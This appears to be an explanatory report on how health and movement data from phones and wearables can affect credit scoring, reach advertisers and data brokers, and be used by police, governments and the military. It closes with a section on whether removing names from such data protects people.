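Discovery, the group behind Vitality, also owns a bank that lowers customers' borrowing rates according to their Vitality Money status. *Discovery Bank’s shared-value design links success to client financial wellbeing* (BusinessLIVE, 2021) lists the five behaviours that determine this status: spending less than they earn, saving, paying off property, investing and having insurance. None of these concerns health, and Discovery says customers who meet exercise goals earn reward points instead. The group therefore has both financial and exercise data and could technically combine them, but there is no evidence that it uses exercise to set loan rates.

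Google forbids apps from using health and fitness data obtained through Android's permissions for lending or judging creditworthiness (*Android Health Permissions*). This rule would stop a loan app from openly asking for heart-rate data, but it depends on Google's enforcement and doesn't cover data such as the time of an online order.

### How an illness can enter a score unnamed

A phone screen lit between midnight and 6 a.m. can suggest disturbed sleep, and Berg and colleagues found that orders placed during those hours were a sign of credit risk. Visiting few places can suggest depression, and in Björkegren and Grissen's data, customers who used their phones in more places were slightly more likely to repay. People with depression also often withdraw from others, and *Credit Risk Estimation with Non-Financial Features* (2025) cites earlier work in which borrowers with few contacts appeared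 riskier.

A lender could therefore charge people with depression more without knowing that they are ill. Suppose that half of borrowers with depression often use their phones at night, compared with 20% of other borrowers. The lender finds that night-time users default more often, so it charges them £40 for a loan and everyone else £20. Borrowers with depression then pay £30 on average, while the others pay £24.

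This could happen for two reasons. Depression might itself lead to missed payments, for example if someone loses income or stops opening letters. The score would then reflect a real risk, although it would make borrowing more expensive for people because they are ill. Alternatively, night-time use might signal impulsive spending in most people but only poor sleep in those with depression. The lender would then overcharge borrowers with depression who were no more likely to default than anyone else. To find out which was true, the lender would need to know who had depression, and most borrowers would not want to disclose that.

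No study appears to have tested either explanation in a lender's data. The link between night-time use and risk also varies. Fortune reported that InVenture, the lender now called Tala, treated more night-time calls as a good sign, because calls were cheaper then, which suggested the borrower was careful with money. Its model might have favoured someone who couldn't sleep. The indirect penalty is technically possible, and probable in some models, but nobody has measured it.

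### Wider access to credit

Phone-based scoring can help people whom banks would otherwise refuse. Björkegren and Grissen's phone models worked about as well for customers without a credit record as for those with one. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a study of M-Shwari in which access to loans made Kenyans about six percentage points less likely to go without essentials after losing income. CFPB (2025), an archived copy of a 2019 post, reports that one US lender's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. These are the lender's own figures, and they combine the effects of new data and machine learning.

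Easier credit can also hurt borrowers. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite annualised interest rates above 100% and default rates as high as 40% on Kenyan digital loans. By 2020, credit bureaus had listed more than 2.6 million Kenyans as bad borrowers, about 15% of them for debts under $2.

Lenders may be able to widen access without using the most revealing data. Mwesigwa and colleagues also cite a study at a Rwandan phone company in which airtime top-ups alone predicted repayment about as well as a much larger set of customer data. Björkegren and Grissen suggest using less sensitive features and giving the lender only a final score. Showing the lender less would protect privacy, but the score could still penalise illness. The case for collecting sleep or movement data would be stronger with evidence that it helps lenders approve people they couldn't approve using records of rent, bills and top-ups.

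### What US lenders must disclose and explain

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. It doesn't list disability or illness, although the Americans with Disabilities Act separately forbids banks to discriminate against disabled customers. The 2025 executive order against disparate-impact cases also covers the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so federal agencies are less likely to challenge a score that unintentionally harms a protected group.

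The 1974 act also entitles a refused applicant to the specific main reasons for the refusal, even if it was based on a sensor-based score. But the lender need not explain why a factor counted against them. It could cite "time of phone use" without mentioning that this may reflect insomnia. An applicant who accepts a smaller or more expensive loan than they asked for generally has no right to reasons under the act. Some Kenyan lenders already lower a risky borrower's limit instead of refusing the loan, and a US lender that did the same might not have to explain why.

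The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets people see and dispute the information credit bureaus hold about them. A company that compiled phone data and sold scores to lenders would probably count as a bureau, but a lender that collected the data through its own app generally would not. That lender's applicants would therefore have fewer rights to see and correct the data. The European Union regulates credit scoring by AI more strictly.

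The 1970 act, as amended in 2003, also bars lenders, with some exceptions, from using medical information to decide who gets credit. This would probably stop a lender from using a person's depression diagnosis. It is less clear whether the ban covers a score based on bedtimes or movement, without any explicit reference to health.

A legal scholar quoted by Virginia Tech warns that people have no way to appeal if a lender dislikes how often they travel or buy clothes. A right to correct errors would let borrowers dispute a debt they never owed, but it wouldn't help someone whose phone correctly recorded that they were awake at 3 a.m.

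## How does health-sensing data reach advertisers and data brokers?

The best-documented route is tracking code that developers build into their apps. The code sends an advertising company a record of what a user does in the app, and the company matches that record to a profile and sells advertisers access to people like that user. In the main US cases against health apps, nearly all the shared information was something people had typed, tapped or bought. Sensor readings could be shared the same way, and phone location already is.

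### From a tapped answer to an audience

A lawsuit over Flo, a period-tracking app, produced an unusually detailed account of how this works. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025) summarises the testimony of Serge Egelman, a computer scientist at Berkeley who tested versions of the app that women used between 2016 and 2019. Flo made every new user complete a short survey, which began by asking whether she wanted to get pregnant or just track her cycle. Her answer then travelled as follows:

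1. She chose an answer and tapped "Next".
2. Flo's code turned the answer into an event, a short record with a name and a value. The name identified the question, and the value might be "GOAL:GET_PREGNANT".
3. Flo's code passed the event to a software kit inside the app, which Meta, Facebook's owner, had written.
4. The kit added identifiers for the phone, including its advertising identifier, a code that lets different apps recognise the same phone. It sent everything to Meta's servers.
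5. Meta could use the identifiers to find her Facebook profile.

The steps on the phone took a fraction of a second, and she didn't see them. The kit collected the same data from women who had no Facebook profile. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before using the advertising identifier to track people, but an email address can serve the same purpose.

When a woman entered the date of her last period in Flo's survey, the event the app sent to Meta recorded only whether she knew the date. After she finished the survey, the app calculated where she was in her cycle and sent that too, with values such as day 16 or "after fertility window". Meta therefore received the app's inference but not the date it was based on. An app that estimated stress or ovulation from watch data could send its estimate in the same way without sending any heart-rate readings, and someone checking for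 leaks of raw sensor data would miss it.

Advertisers use these events to define an audience. They give Meta a rule, such as "people who have installed my app", and Meta shows the advertisement to matching profiles. The advertiser pays to reach these people but normally gets no list of their names. Flo itself bought advertisements this way, and two of its audiences relied on events of the kind the kit sent. Meta also used data from the kit to improve its advertising algorithms and machine-learning models.

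### The cases against health apps

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, settled four prominent cases of this kind between 2021 and 2023. The table lists its allegations. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court tested the allegations in the FTC's own cases.

| App | What it shared | Recipients | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flo, period tracker (2021) | Events revealing periods and pregnancy | Facebook, Google and two analytics firms | No fine; had to notify users and get consent for future sharing |
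| GoodRx, drug discounts (2023) | Medicines and health conditions, with contact details or identifiers | Facebook, Google, Criteo and others | $1.5 million penalty |
| BetterHelp, online therapy (2023) | Email and IP addresses, answers to a mental-health questionnaire | Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo, Pinterest | $7.8 million for refunds to customers |
| Premom, ovulation tracker (2023) | Fertility events, location, device identifiers | Google, the analytics firm AppsFlyer, two Chinese firms | $100,000 to the FTC and $100,000 to two states and Washington, DC |

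Of the four cases, only Premom's clearly involved sensor data, because the app shared phone location as well as fertility events. None was about heart rate, sleep or movement data from a wearable. Wearable makers may share less with advertisers than these apps did. But a regulator can recognise an event labelled "pregnant" far more easily than a pregnancy inferred from a month of heart rates, so the cases may understate how much sensor data companies share.

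Some companies shared health data without tracking code, by uploading customer lists. The FTC alleged that GoodRx listed people who had bought particular medicines, including drugs for heart disease and high blood pressure, and uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising identifiers to Facebook. Facebook matched these details to profiles so that GoodRx could show those people health-related advertisements. BetterHelp gave Facebook its customers' email addresses so that Facebook could find similar people who might also want therapy. The presence of an email address on BetterHelp's list revealed that its owner had sought therapy.

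Disputes continued after the 2023 settlements. In July 2026, the FTC, Utah and California sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers, alleging that it shared patients' health information with Meta and Snap (Levine, 2026, *Hims & Hers Sued Over Sharing Health Data With Meta, Snap*). The company denies the allegations. This case, too, concerns information people gave a company about the treatment they wanted, not sensor data.

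### Flo's users against Meta

Women who had used Flo also sued the companies involved. Google, the analytics firm Flurry and Flo settled for a total of $59.5 million, according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the women's law firms. Meta went to trial, and on 1 August 2025 a jury found that it had broken California's law against eavesdropping on confidential communications.

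Meta argued that Flo had chosen which events to send, and that Meta's terms forbade developers from sending health information. Judge James Donato replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to hold Meta responsible anyway. Meta had designed the kit, encouraged developers to use it and profited from the data. One of its privacy managers acknowledged knowing since 2016 that the kit might transmit health information. Meta could have blocked such data but did not restrict it until several months after February 2019, when the period covered by the lawsuit ended.

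Meta also argued that the women had agreed to its privacy policy, which said that apps could report "how you use their services". Donato found that a reasonable user could read this without realising that it covered her answers about pregnancy. Flo had promised in its privacy policy not to share information about cycles and pregnancy with outside companies. A careful user who read that promise and Meta's ban on health data would have wrongly concluded that her answers would not be shared.

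Meta's third argument was that it had received only a second-hand copy of what the women told Flo. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the evidence showed that Meta's code recorded each exchange as it happened. The finding matters beyond Flo because much tracking code works in a similar way. But the women won under an eavesdropping law. A separate medical-privacy claim against Flo looked likely to fail before Flo settled, because the judge doubted that the evidence made the app's users "patients" in the legal sense.

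Donato upheld the verdict in September 2025, and Meta prepared to appeal, according to *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions* (Grande, 2025). California's law sets damages of $5,000 per violation even if the victim lost no money. The women's lawyers estimated there could be 1.6 million claimants, according to *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). One violation each would cost Meta $8 billion, the upper figure in *Google, Flo privacy settlement 'seems fine'* (Swift, 2025). By August 2026, *Meta's litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion* (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026) gave a lower potential total.

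As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have set a final amount. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reports that the judge said in late October he would approve the $59.5 million settlement with the other companies. Even $6 billion would be more than 600 times what the four companies in the table agreed to pay in their government settlements. If the award survives an appeal, private lawsuits could deter this kind of sharing far more than the FTC's penalties have.

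Google and Flo have begun a multi-year partnership. Google told TechRadar that it asks users for explicit consent when they set up its Health Coach (*'Google Health Coach onboarding incorporates explicit consent'*). Nothing reported about the partnership suggests that it involves advertising.

### What data brokers offer

Brokers can buy data from app developers or gather it through their own software kits. Texas alleges that Allstate's data company collected drivers' movements this way. Brokers can also collect data from advertising auctions. Apps often offer advertising space to many bidders at once and send each of them a description of the phone, which may include its advertising identifier and location. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the broker Mobilewalla had kept such data even from auctions it lost.

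Most of the evidence on these auctions concerns location data, which can still reveal a good deal about health. A phone that is at a cancer clinic for an hour each week probably belongs to a patient, a relative or someone who works there. Brokers have sold location data to government agencies as well as to advertisers.

In a 2023 study, Joanne Kim, a researcher at Duke University, tested how easily a buyer could get mental-health data from brokers. She contacted 37 brokers, of which 26 replied and 11 were willing and able to sell it. They offered information on people with depression, anxiety, insomnia, attention disorders and bipolar disorder, in some cases along with age, ethnicity, postcode, religion, net worth or credit score. One broker quoted $275 for 5,000 aggregated records, or 5.5 cents each. Others charged $75,000 or $100,000 a year for continuing access. Some of the data included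 names and addresses, and it was often unclear whether brokers would remove them.

Kim's study shows that a market exists and that brokers asked a new buyer few questions. It doesn't show that the data came from phones or wearables, or that the people listed had the conditions. A broker might label someone depressed because of a survey answer, a purchase or a model's prediction, and a wrong label could harm that person as much as a correct one.

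### Advertisements timed to a craving

A typed answer or a purchase shows an advertiser what a person might want, and a continuous record from a watch or phone might also reveal when that person is easiest to persuade. Advertisers can already choose the time of day and place an advertisement appears, but they do so for whole groups. With a model that had learned one person's habits, they could time advertisements for that person.

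Researchers who want to help smokers need the same kind of prediction. Antoni, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Urge Regulation Assistant (AURA)*, propose a smartwatch and phone system that would predict a craving and offer a distraction or encouragement before the person smokes. It would collect movement, heart rate, location and phone activity. To plan it, they interviewed ten men, six smokers and four who had quit. Seven described smoking after routine events such as meals, commuting, toilet breaks or leaving work, and others mentioned stress or lying awake at night. A watch and phone could plausibly detect many of these situations.

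In their ethics statement, Antoni and colleagues warn that "a commercial actor could time advertisements to predicted craving moments". They add that others could adapt the method to exploit urges to gamble or spend. Since many countries ban most tobacco advertising, sellers of gambling, alcohol or fast food might have more use for the method than cigarette makers. The team has not yet built or tested a craving predictor, so the warning is a forecast. They plan to limit access to their data and models, but this would not stop a company from developing its own.

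An advertiser could also profit from a predictor that is too inaccurate for a health app. One of the men said he would probably uninstall the app if it wrongly flagged him as smoking after a long period without cigarettes. A mistimed advertisement looks like any other, so the advertiser loses very little.

Suppose a person has a craving in 100 of 1,000 half-hour periods. They buy an advertised product 5% of the time if they see the advertisement during a craving, and 1% of the time if they see it at another time. The predictor has 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity, like the imaginary depression test described earlier.

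| When the advertisement appears | Times shown | During a craving | Expected purchases | Purchases per 100 advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In every period | 1,000 | 100 | 14 | 1.4 |
| Only when the predictor flags a craving | 340 | 70 | 6.2 | 1.8 |

As with the depression test, about four in five of the predictor's flags are wrong, but each advertisement still produces about 30% more purchases. A health app with the same predictor would interrupt its user 270 times for no reason. The purchase rates are invented, and the gain would disappear if cravings had no effect on buying, or could be larger if the advertisement itself set off a craving. One of the interviewed men worried that even a well-meant warning might make him think of smoking.

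Evidence that phone data can predict impulsive behaviour is weak. In *mPulse Mobile Sensing Model for Passive Detection of Impulsive Behavior*, Wen, Sobolev and colleagues (2021) followed 26 people for three weeks and recorded only when they made or received calls, charged their phones and unlocked their screens. They trained a model on 25 people and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each participant. The model's predictions correlated with actual scores at 0.43 for one personality trait, sensation seeking, but it did not predict the other impulsivity traits.

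The study also looked for changes from day to day. Phone use correlated at 0.79 with how strongly people preferred a small reward now to a larger one later, which is close to what a seller would want to know. But Wen and colleagues appear to have calculated this correlation on the data they used to fit the model, so it probably overstates how well the model would work on new people. Phone use had almost no correlation with how impulsive participants said they felt that morning or evening. Yet the model reportedly sorted the morning answers into high and low with 80% accuracy, which makes the study's other accuracy figures hard to trust too.

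Even if these results held up, the model might identify a more impulsive day but not the ten minutes in which someone was about to give in to an impulse, because it used the previous 24 hours of phone data. Wen and colleagues still warn that such data could help companies provoke impulse purchases or target advertisements. Their concern is reasonable because many apps can detect when someone is using the phone, and Mulvenna and colleagues cite research that used screen activity to predict personality types.

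The technology to deliver advertisements timed to cravings or impulses already exists. Flo's events reached Meta almost at once, and advertising systems routinely choose what to show as an app or page opens. But everyday devices can't yet reliably predict cravings or impulses. No published case shows an advertiser using a wearable to time its messages to either, although outsiders would struggle to detect this because they can't tell from an advertisement why it appeared when it did.

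### Free services and unnamed audiences

Companies reply that advertising pays for services people would otherwise have to buy, which is partly true. An app that finds new users cheaply can charge less, and some people who rely on a free period tracker or drug coupon could not afford to pay for it. A complete ban on advertising in health apps could leave them worse off.

But this argument supports showing advertisements, not sending a woman's pregnancy plans to Meta. A period tracker could show all its users the same vitamin advertisement without telling any outside company what they had entered. It might earn less from each advertisement, and companies that defend detailed tracking should show how much less. The argument also doesn't apply to BetterHelp, whose customers were already paying for therapy when it used their email addresses to find more customers. And people can't agree to trade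 their data for a free service if the privacy policy promises to keep that data private, as Flo's did.

Companies also say that advertisers reach audiences, not named individuals, which is a fairly accurate description of what an advertiser usually sees. In Flo's case, the FTC said that the data carried an advertising identifier and not a name or address, according to MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds*. But Meta could match that identifier to a Facebook profile, which usually has a name on it, so Meta could identify the woman even though the vitamin maker could not.

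She can also lose her anonymity to the advertiser by clicking on an advertisement. If a company shows an advertisement only to people interested in a heart drug, it can infer that anyone who clicks on it probably has a heart condition or cares for someone who does. Once the visitor enters a name and address to order something, the company can store that inference alongside them. Some of the brokers in Kim's study offered data that already included names.

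Leaving out names protects people from some harms, such as an employer looking up a particular applicant. It offers little protection against manipulation, because a gambling company could reach someone when they are vulnerable without knowing who they are.

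## How could police and governments use it?

Police already use sensing data in criminal cases, mostly to establish where someone was or when they moved. A government can demand the data from the company that holds them, buy them from a data broker, or collect them through its own programme. Most documented demands and purchases involve location. Heart rate, sleep and temperature have mattered much less so far, except in the military, which collects them from its own members.

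### Steps and heartbeats in court

In December 2015, Richard Dabate told police that an intruder had chased his wife, Connie, into the basement of their Connecticut home and shot her. Connie was wearing a Fitbit on her hip. According to the Connecticut Supreme Court's *State v. Dabate* (2025), she got home at 9:18 a.m. and the device stopped recording steps at 10:05. The lawyers Cheng de Castro and Hopkins (2025) explain that this undermined Dabate's claim that she died as soon as she arrived. A jury convicted him of murder in 2022, and the judge sentenced him to 65 years in prison.

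On appeal, Dabate argued that the Fitbit evidence was unreliable because the state's expert could not explain the company's secret formula for turning sensor readings into steps. The court rejected this argument in March 2025 and upheld the conviction. The expert had tested the same model, though not Connie's own device, and found that it counted steps more accurately than a tracker made for research. The jury also had Connie's Facebook activity, records from the home alarm and her husband's DNA on the gun.

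A step count records movement fairly directly, but an estimate that a suspect was anxious or drunk would depend on a model's inference, and models of mood are often wrong about individuals. The ruling gives little support for using such estimates in court.

Data from an Ohio man's pacemaker needed more interpretation. Ross Compton said he had packed some belongings and thrown them out of a window when his house caught fire in 2016. Police got a warrant for his pacemaker data, and a cardiologist who reviewed the data thought his account highly improbable. A judge allowed the evidence in 2017, but Compton died before a jury could consider it.

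### What Carpenter protects

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant to search, and to get one they must persuade a judge that they have probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. But under the third-party doctrine, courts held that people who voluntarily gave information to a bank or phone company could no longer expect it to stay private, so police could often get such records with a subpoena, which doesn't require probable cause.

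The Supreme Court limited this doctrine in 2018. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained, without a warrant, 127 days of records showing which phone masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. The court ruled 5–4 that this was a search. According to Justia's summary of *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the records let the government retrace a person's past movements. The court contrasted this "exhaustive chronicle" with the limited information in its earlier cases.

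In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the protection to location data held by app companies in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had obtained a warrant ordering Google to produce data on every phone within 150 metres of a credit union during one hour. They narrowed the list in stages until Google gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

The government argued that police had obtained only two hours of Chatrie's movements and that he had chosen to switch on Google's Location History. The court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. It reasoned that even two hours can reveal something deeply private, and that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", in Justice Elena Kagan's words (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Chatrie's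 conviction will probably stand because the police relied on the warrant in good faith, according to UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026).

Neither case involved heart rate or sleep data. Much of the reasoning applies to such data, since a watch also records continuously and automatically, and after Chatrie it is harder to argue that wearers give up their privacy by switching it on. But a judge could limit both rulings to location data, or decide that they don't cover a smart ring because people can live a normal modern life without one. The legal scholar Daniel Solove (2026) argues more broadly in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* that Chatrie dramatically curtails the third-party doctrine and will force a rethink of many kinds of data gathering. For now, a company that receives a subpoena for someone's sleep records may have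 to decide for itself whether to insist on a warrant.

### What each maker tells its users

A warrant is of little use if the company can't read the data. In its July 2026 review of ten makers, EFF checked whether each company can read its users' data and what it tells them about government requests.

| Company | Publishes reports on government requests | Promises to notify users | End-to-end encryption |
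|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes | Yes | Yes, for data in its Health app |
| Google, including Fitbit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oura | No, but considering it | Yes, since June 2026 | No |
| Whoop | No | Yes | No |
| Suunto | No, but open to it | No policy found | No |
| Amazfit, Coros, Garmin, Hume, Polar | No policy found | No policy found | No |

The review relied on published policies and the companies' replies, not on technical tests, as CyberInsider points out. EFF also looked for ways to keep data off the makers' servers. Apple Watch owners can switch off iCloud sharing, which keeps their health data on the phone. Some Garmin and Polar watches work without uploading anything, though some models lose features. Police could still seize the phone or watch.

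When a company promises to notify users of government demands for their data, they have a chance to challenge a demand in court, unless the law or a judge forbids the company to tell them. Published reports let outsiders see how often a company hands over data. Oura told the journalist Zack Whittaker that it receives "infrequent" government requests and resists those that are invalid or too broad. Whittaker reports in this week in security's *Oura says it gets government demands for user data* that the company would not say how many it receives or how often it complies. Oura has sold more than 5.5 million rings, so "infrequent" could mean a handful of requests or several hundred.

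### Buying what a warrant would otherwise require

Carpenter and Chatrie both concerned data that police had compelled a company to hand over. Government agencies argue that they don't need a warrant to buy data on the open market because buying it is not a search. A federal privacy law generally stops phone companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but it doesn't cover most brokers, which collect similar information from apps and advertising auctions. An agency can therefore buy records of a phone's movements from a broker even when it would need a warrant to demand them from the phone company.

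The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether the government can buy such data from brokers. In Chatrie it wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand the information", which leaves room for the government to argue that buying it is different. But the court also held that people can reasonably expect their location records to stay private, and it is hard to see why a payment to a broker should change what they expect. Solove answers "Maybe" when asked whether the government can still buy such data after Chatrie.

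The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the US agency that enforces gun laws, tried a tool called Webloc, which uses location data from apps and advertising networks to show which phones were in an area at a given time. *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns* (Tau and Richer, 2026) reports that two members of Congress learned the agency had run more than 300 searches without a warrant, over 200 of them tied to active cases. In an arson investigation, a prosecutor and a judge raised concerns, and the agency had to get a court order for phone-mast records instead. ATF cancelled the contract in June 2026, saying the tool did not meet its needs.

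Other agencies continue to buy location data. In March 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told senators that the bureau buys commercially available information and that this has produced valuable intelligence. His statement reversed what his predecessor had told Congress in 2023 (Washington Times, 2026). Senator Tom Cotton defended the practice. Unlike an advertiser, the FBI can arrest people, which is a reason to restrict what it buys, even if it seems odd to bar it from buying what an advertiser can. The arson case also shows that investigators can sometimes get what they need through a court. A bipartisan bill would require a court order for such purchases.

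None of this evidence shows police buying heart-rate or sleep data. EFF says Penlink, which sells Webloc, promotes fitness trackers to police as an "overlooked source", but EFF describes police getting those data through subpoenas and warrants.

### The orders against location brokers

The FTC has restricted several brokers whose data could reveal visits to clinics. In 2024 it banned X-Mode from selling or using sensitive location data, its first ban of this kind. It also issued a final order against Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, which it accused of selling lists of people who had visited healthcare facilities and places of worship (FTC, 2025). It alleged that they also used location data for commercial and government purposes without verifying that people had consented. The companies said they gathered more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion phones, according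 to The Record.

The FTC sued a third broker, Kochava, in 2022 and settled in May 2026. Kochava neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars Kochava and its subsidiary from selling or sharing data about visits to medical facilities and other sensitive places, unless the person has consented and the data are used to provide a service they asked for.

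The Kochava order does not apply to data that federal agencies use for national security, which it defines broadly enough to include "internal security". It also does not apply when police are responding to an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A local police force investigating an abortion would not normally fit either exception, so Kochava could not sell the force a list of visitors to a clinic that the company had identified as sensitive. The force could still try to buy one from a broker that is not under such an order.

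Three former federal officials compare the Kochava and X-Mode orders in Notice & Comment's *FTC’s Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*. The X-Mode order bars the company from using sensitive location data in its products, while the Kochava order bans only selling or sharing it. The X-Mode order also protected union offices and places offering shelter or social services to refugees and immigrants, which the Kochava order leaves off its list. This could matter because the Department of Homeland Security buys location data and asked companies in January 2026 how advertising data might help with deportations.

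### Reproductive health

The Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, and many states then banned most abortions. In those states, prosecutors might use menstrual cycle, temperature and location data as evidence. Body temperature rises after ovulation and usually stays higher in early pregnancy. Temperature data from a ring showing a long rise followed by a fall, app records of two missed periods and phone location data showing an hour at a clinic could together suggest an abortion.

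Fortune (2024) quotes Duke University researchers who warn that data from period-tracking apps can be used to "detect or infer abortions", and that police can now request the data as evidence. Such inference is technically plausible, but cycle and temperature data can't reliably distinguish an abortion from a miscarriage. A clinic visit doesn't prove an abortion either, since many clinics also offer contraception and cancer screening.

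The best-known prosecutions have relied on what people wrote or searched for. In Nebraska, police used a warrant in 2022 to get Facebook messages in which a mother and her teenage daughter discussed abortion pills. Both pleaded guilty to charges arising from the abortion and the disposal of the remains, and the mother received a two-year prison sentence. In Mississippi, prosecutors charged a woman with murder after she lost a pregnancy in 2017, citing her phone searches for abortion pills. They later dropped the charge, and a second grand jury declined to indict her.

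A message about taking abortion pills is much stronger evidence of intent than a temperature curve, so prosecutors have had little need for data from wearables. No well-known abortion prosecution appears to have relied on cycle or temperature data from an app or ring, although many such cases receive little publicity. The data could still do harm without being used in court, for example by giving police a reason to question someone or search her phone.

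Location data pose a more immediate risk because police can already buy them. According to The Record, Venntel reportedly supplied data to Locate X, a tool precise enough to follow a phone to an abortion clinic. This shows that such tracking is possible, but it isn't evidence that a prosecutor has used it.

### Rings for sailors and soldiers

In August 2025 Oura announced that it would open a factory in Texas to supply the US Defense Department, its largest business customer. Oura also mentioned Palantir in the announcement, a data-analysis company that works for US immigration enforcement. Some customers concluded that Oura was giving their data to the government and posted videos urging others to stop wearing the ring.

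Oura's chief executive, Tom Hale, replied that neither the department nor Palantir could see customers' data. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) explains in *Ōura CEO insists they’ll never sell your data* that Oura was using FedStart, a Palantir hosting service that already meets government security rules. Google and Anthropic use it too, according to BGR's *Why Are Some People Getting Rid Of Their Oura Rings?*. There is no evidence that consumers' data went to the military. Hale had said earlier that Oura was bound by HIPAA, although that law generally doesn't cover its consumer service.

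The US military collects health data from its own members. Biometric Update's *US defense agency awards Ouraring $97M for biometric sensor devices* reports a $96.1 million contract for rings and related services. In its announcement, Oura said it had supplied tens of thousands of rings since 2019. The Navy began the research behind one project after 17 sailors died in two ship collisions in 2017 that investigators linked to fatigue. For the project, Oura said 1,600 volunteers in an aircraft carrier's strike group would wear rings, and researchers would use de-identified sleep data to advise commanders on the crew's readiness.

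Other uses focus more on individuals. Oura says its platform will give commanders and performance coaches "individual and unit insights", and it offers early illness detection that alerts both command and the wearer. Army researchers gave rings to more than 400 soldiers to help predict who would pass an equipment test at the first attempt. Oura suggests using the results to personalise training, but a commander could also use such a prediction to decide who gets an assignment.

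There appears to be no documented case of a commander penalising someone because of ring data. But the ADA's limits on medical examinations don't cover uniformed service members, so they have less protection than civilian staff. They may also find it harder to turn down a voluntary study their commander supports.

Service members' devices can also expose the military. In November 2017 the fitness app Strava published a world map of its users' combined routes. Observers noticed in January 2018 that joggers' routes outlined US bases in places such as Syria and Afghanistan. The map showed no names, and finding the bases required no hacking. In August 2018 the Defense Department banned personnel from using location features on their devices in operational areas.

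### When access helps

Wearable data can also clear a suspect. After Nicole VanderHeyden's murder in Wisconsin in 2016, police first arrested her boyfriend. His Fitbit had recorded only about a dozen steps around the time of the killing, which supported his account that he was at home. A jury later convicted another man, George Burch, and the state's supreme court upheld the use of the Fitbit data in 2021. Such an alibi isn't conclusive, because a killer could leave a tracker at home, though a continuous heart-rate record would be harder to fake. Because innocent people can volunteer their own records, alibis better support letting people download their data than letting police search everyone's.

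When someone goes missing, police may not have time to get a warrant. US law already lets phone and internet companies voluntarily hand over records in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury, and the Kochava order makes a similar exception. A warrant requirement with an emergency exception would still let police look up a missing hiker's last recorded position.

Public-health agencies could use wearables to detect outbreaks, because infections often raise a person's resting heart rate. In April 2020 Germany's public-health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, launched an app through which more than 500,000 people volunteered data from their watches and fitness trackers. The institute used the data to estimate where fevers were rising. But the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, found that for many devices the institute fetched the records directly from the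 makers' servers, which gave it access to more personal information than it needed. A health agency can tell whether fevers are rising in Hamburg from a daily average for the city, without seeing each wearer's heart rate.

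## Does removing names protect people, and what works better?

Removing names protects people from anyone who has only that one dataset. It protects them much less from someone who can match it to a second dataset that includes names, as an employer or insurer may be able to do. Most of the very high success rates reported for such matching come from small tests or favourable conditions, but they still show that removing names is weak protection. Stronger technical safeguards exist, but each blocks only some kinds of misuse.

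Companies and researchers still rely heavily on removing names. *LSM-2* (2025), a paper on a model trained on wearable data, quotes consent wording promising that the data would not include a name, an email address or "other information that directly identifies you". *C-AAE* (2025), a paper on hiding identity in movement data, warns that removing user IDs protects only against specific attacks.

### Matching two datasets

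De-identification means removing names and other direct identifiers from a dataset. Re-identification means linking a record back to the person it describes, usually by matching it with a second dataset. Suppose a hospital's research file has no names but includes a 47-year-old woman, born in Peru, who walked 11,200 steps on Monday and has diabetes. Her employer has a file of names, ages, countries of birth and step counts. If only one employee matches and the employer knows she was a patient at that hospital, it can work out that she has diabetes.

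Na, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of threat in *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*. In their scenario, a healthcare network shares de-identified patient records, including activity data from a weight-loss programme, with an employer. The employer already has its staff's names, demographic details and activity data from a wellness programme.

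To simulate this, the researchers used data on 14,451 people from a US national health survey who had worn a movement sensor on the hip for a week. They put each person's activity from Monday to Wednesday in one file and from Thursday and Friday in another. Both files also included each person's age, sex, education, household income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth. The researchers trained a model on the first file, then tested whether it could match each person in the second to the right record number, which stood in for a name. The table shows the results for the 4,720 adults from 2003–2004.

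| What the model could match on | Adults matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Activity only, as daily totals | 0.2% |
| Activity only, in 20-minute blocks | 5.9% |
| Age, sex and activity | 32% |
| Six demographic facts only | 81% |
| Six demographic facts and daily activity totals | 87% |
| Six demographic facts and activity in 20-minute blocks | 95% |

Machine learning re-identified the activity data of about 95% of adults in the study, but this depended more on demographics than on how people moved. Demographics alone identified 81% of the adults, and activity alone identified about 6%.

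Demographics are so revealing because each added trait multiplies the number of possible combinations. Sixty possible ages and two sexes make 120 combinations, so among 4,720 adults, an average of 39 would share each one. Adding five levels of education and ten income bands makes 6,000 combinations, more than there are adults.

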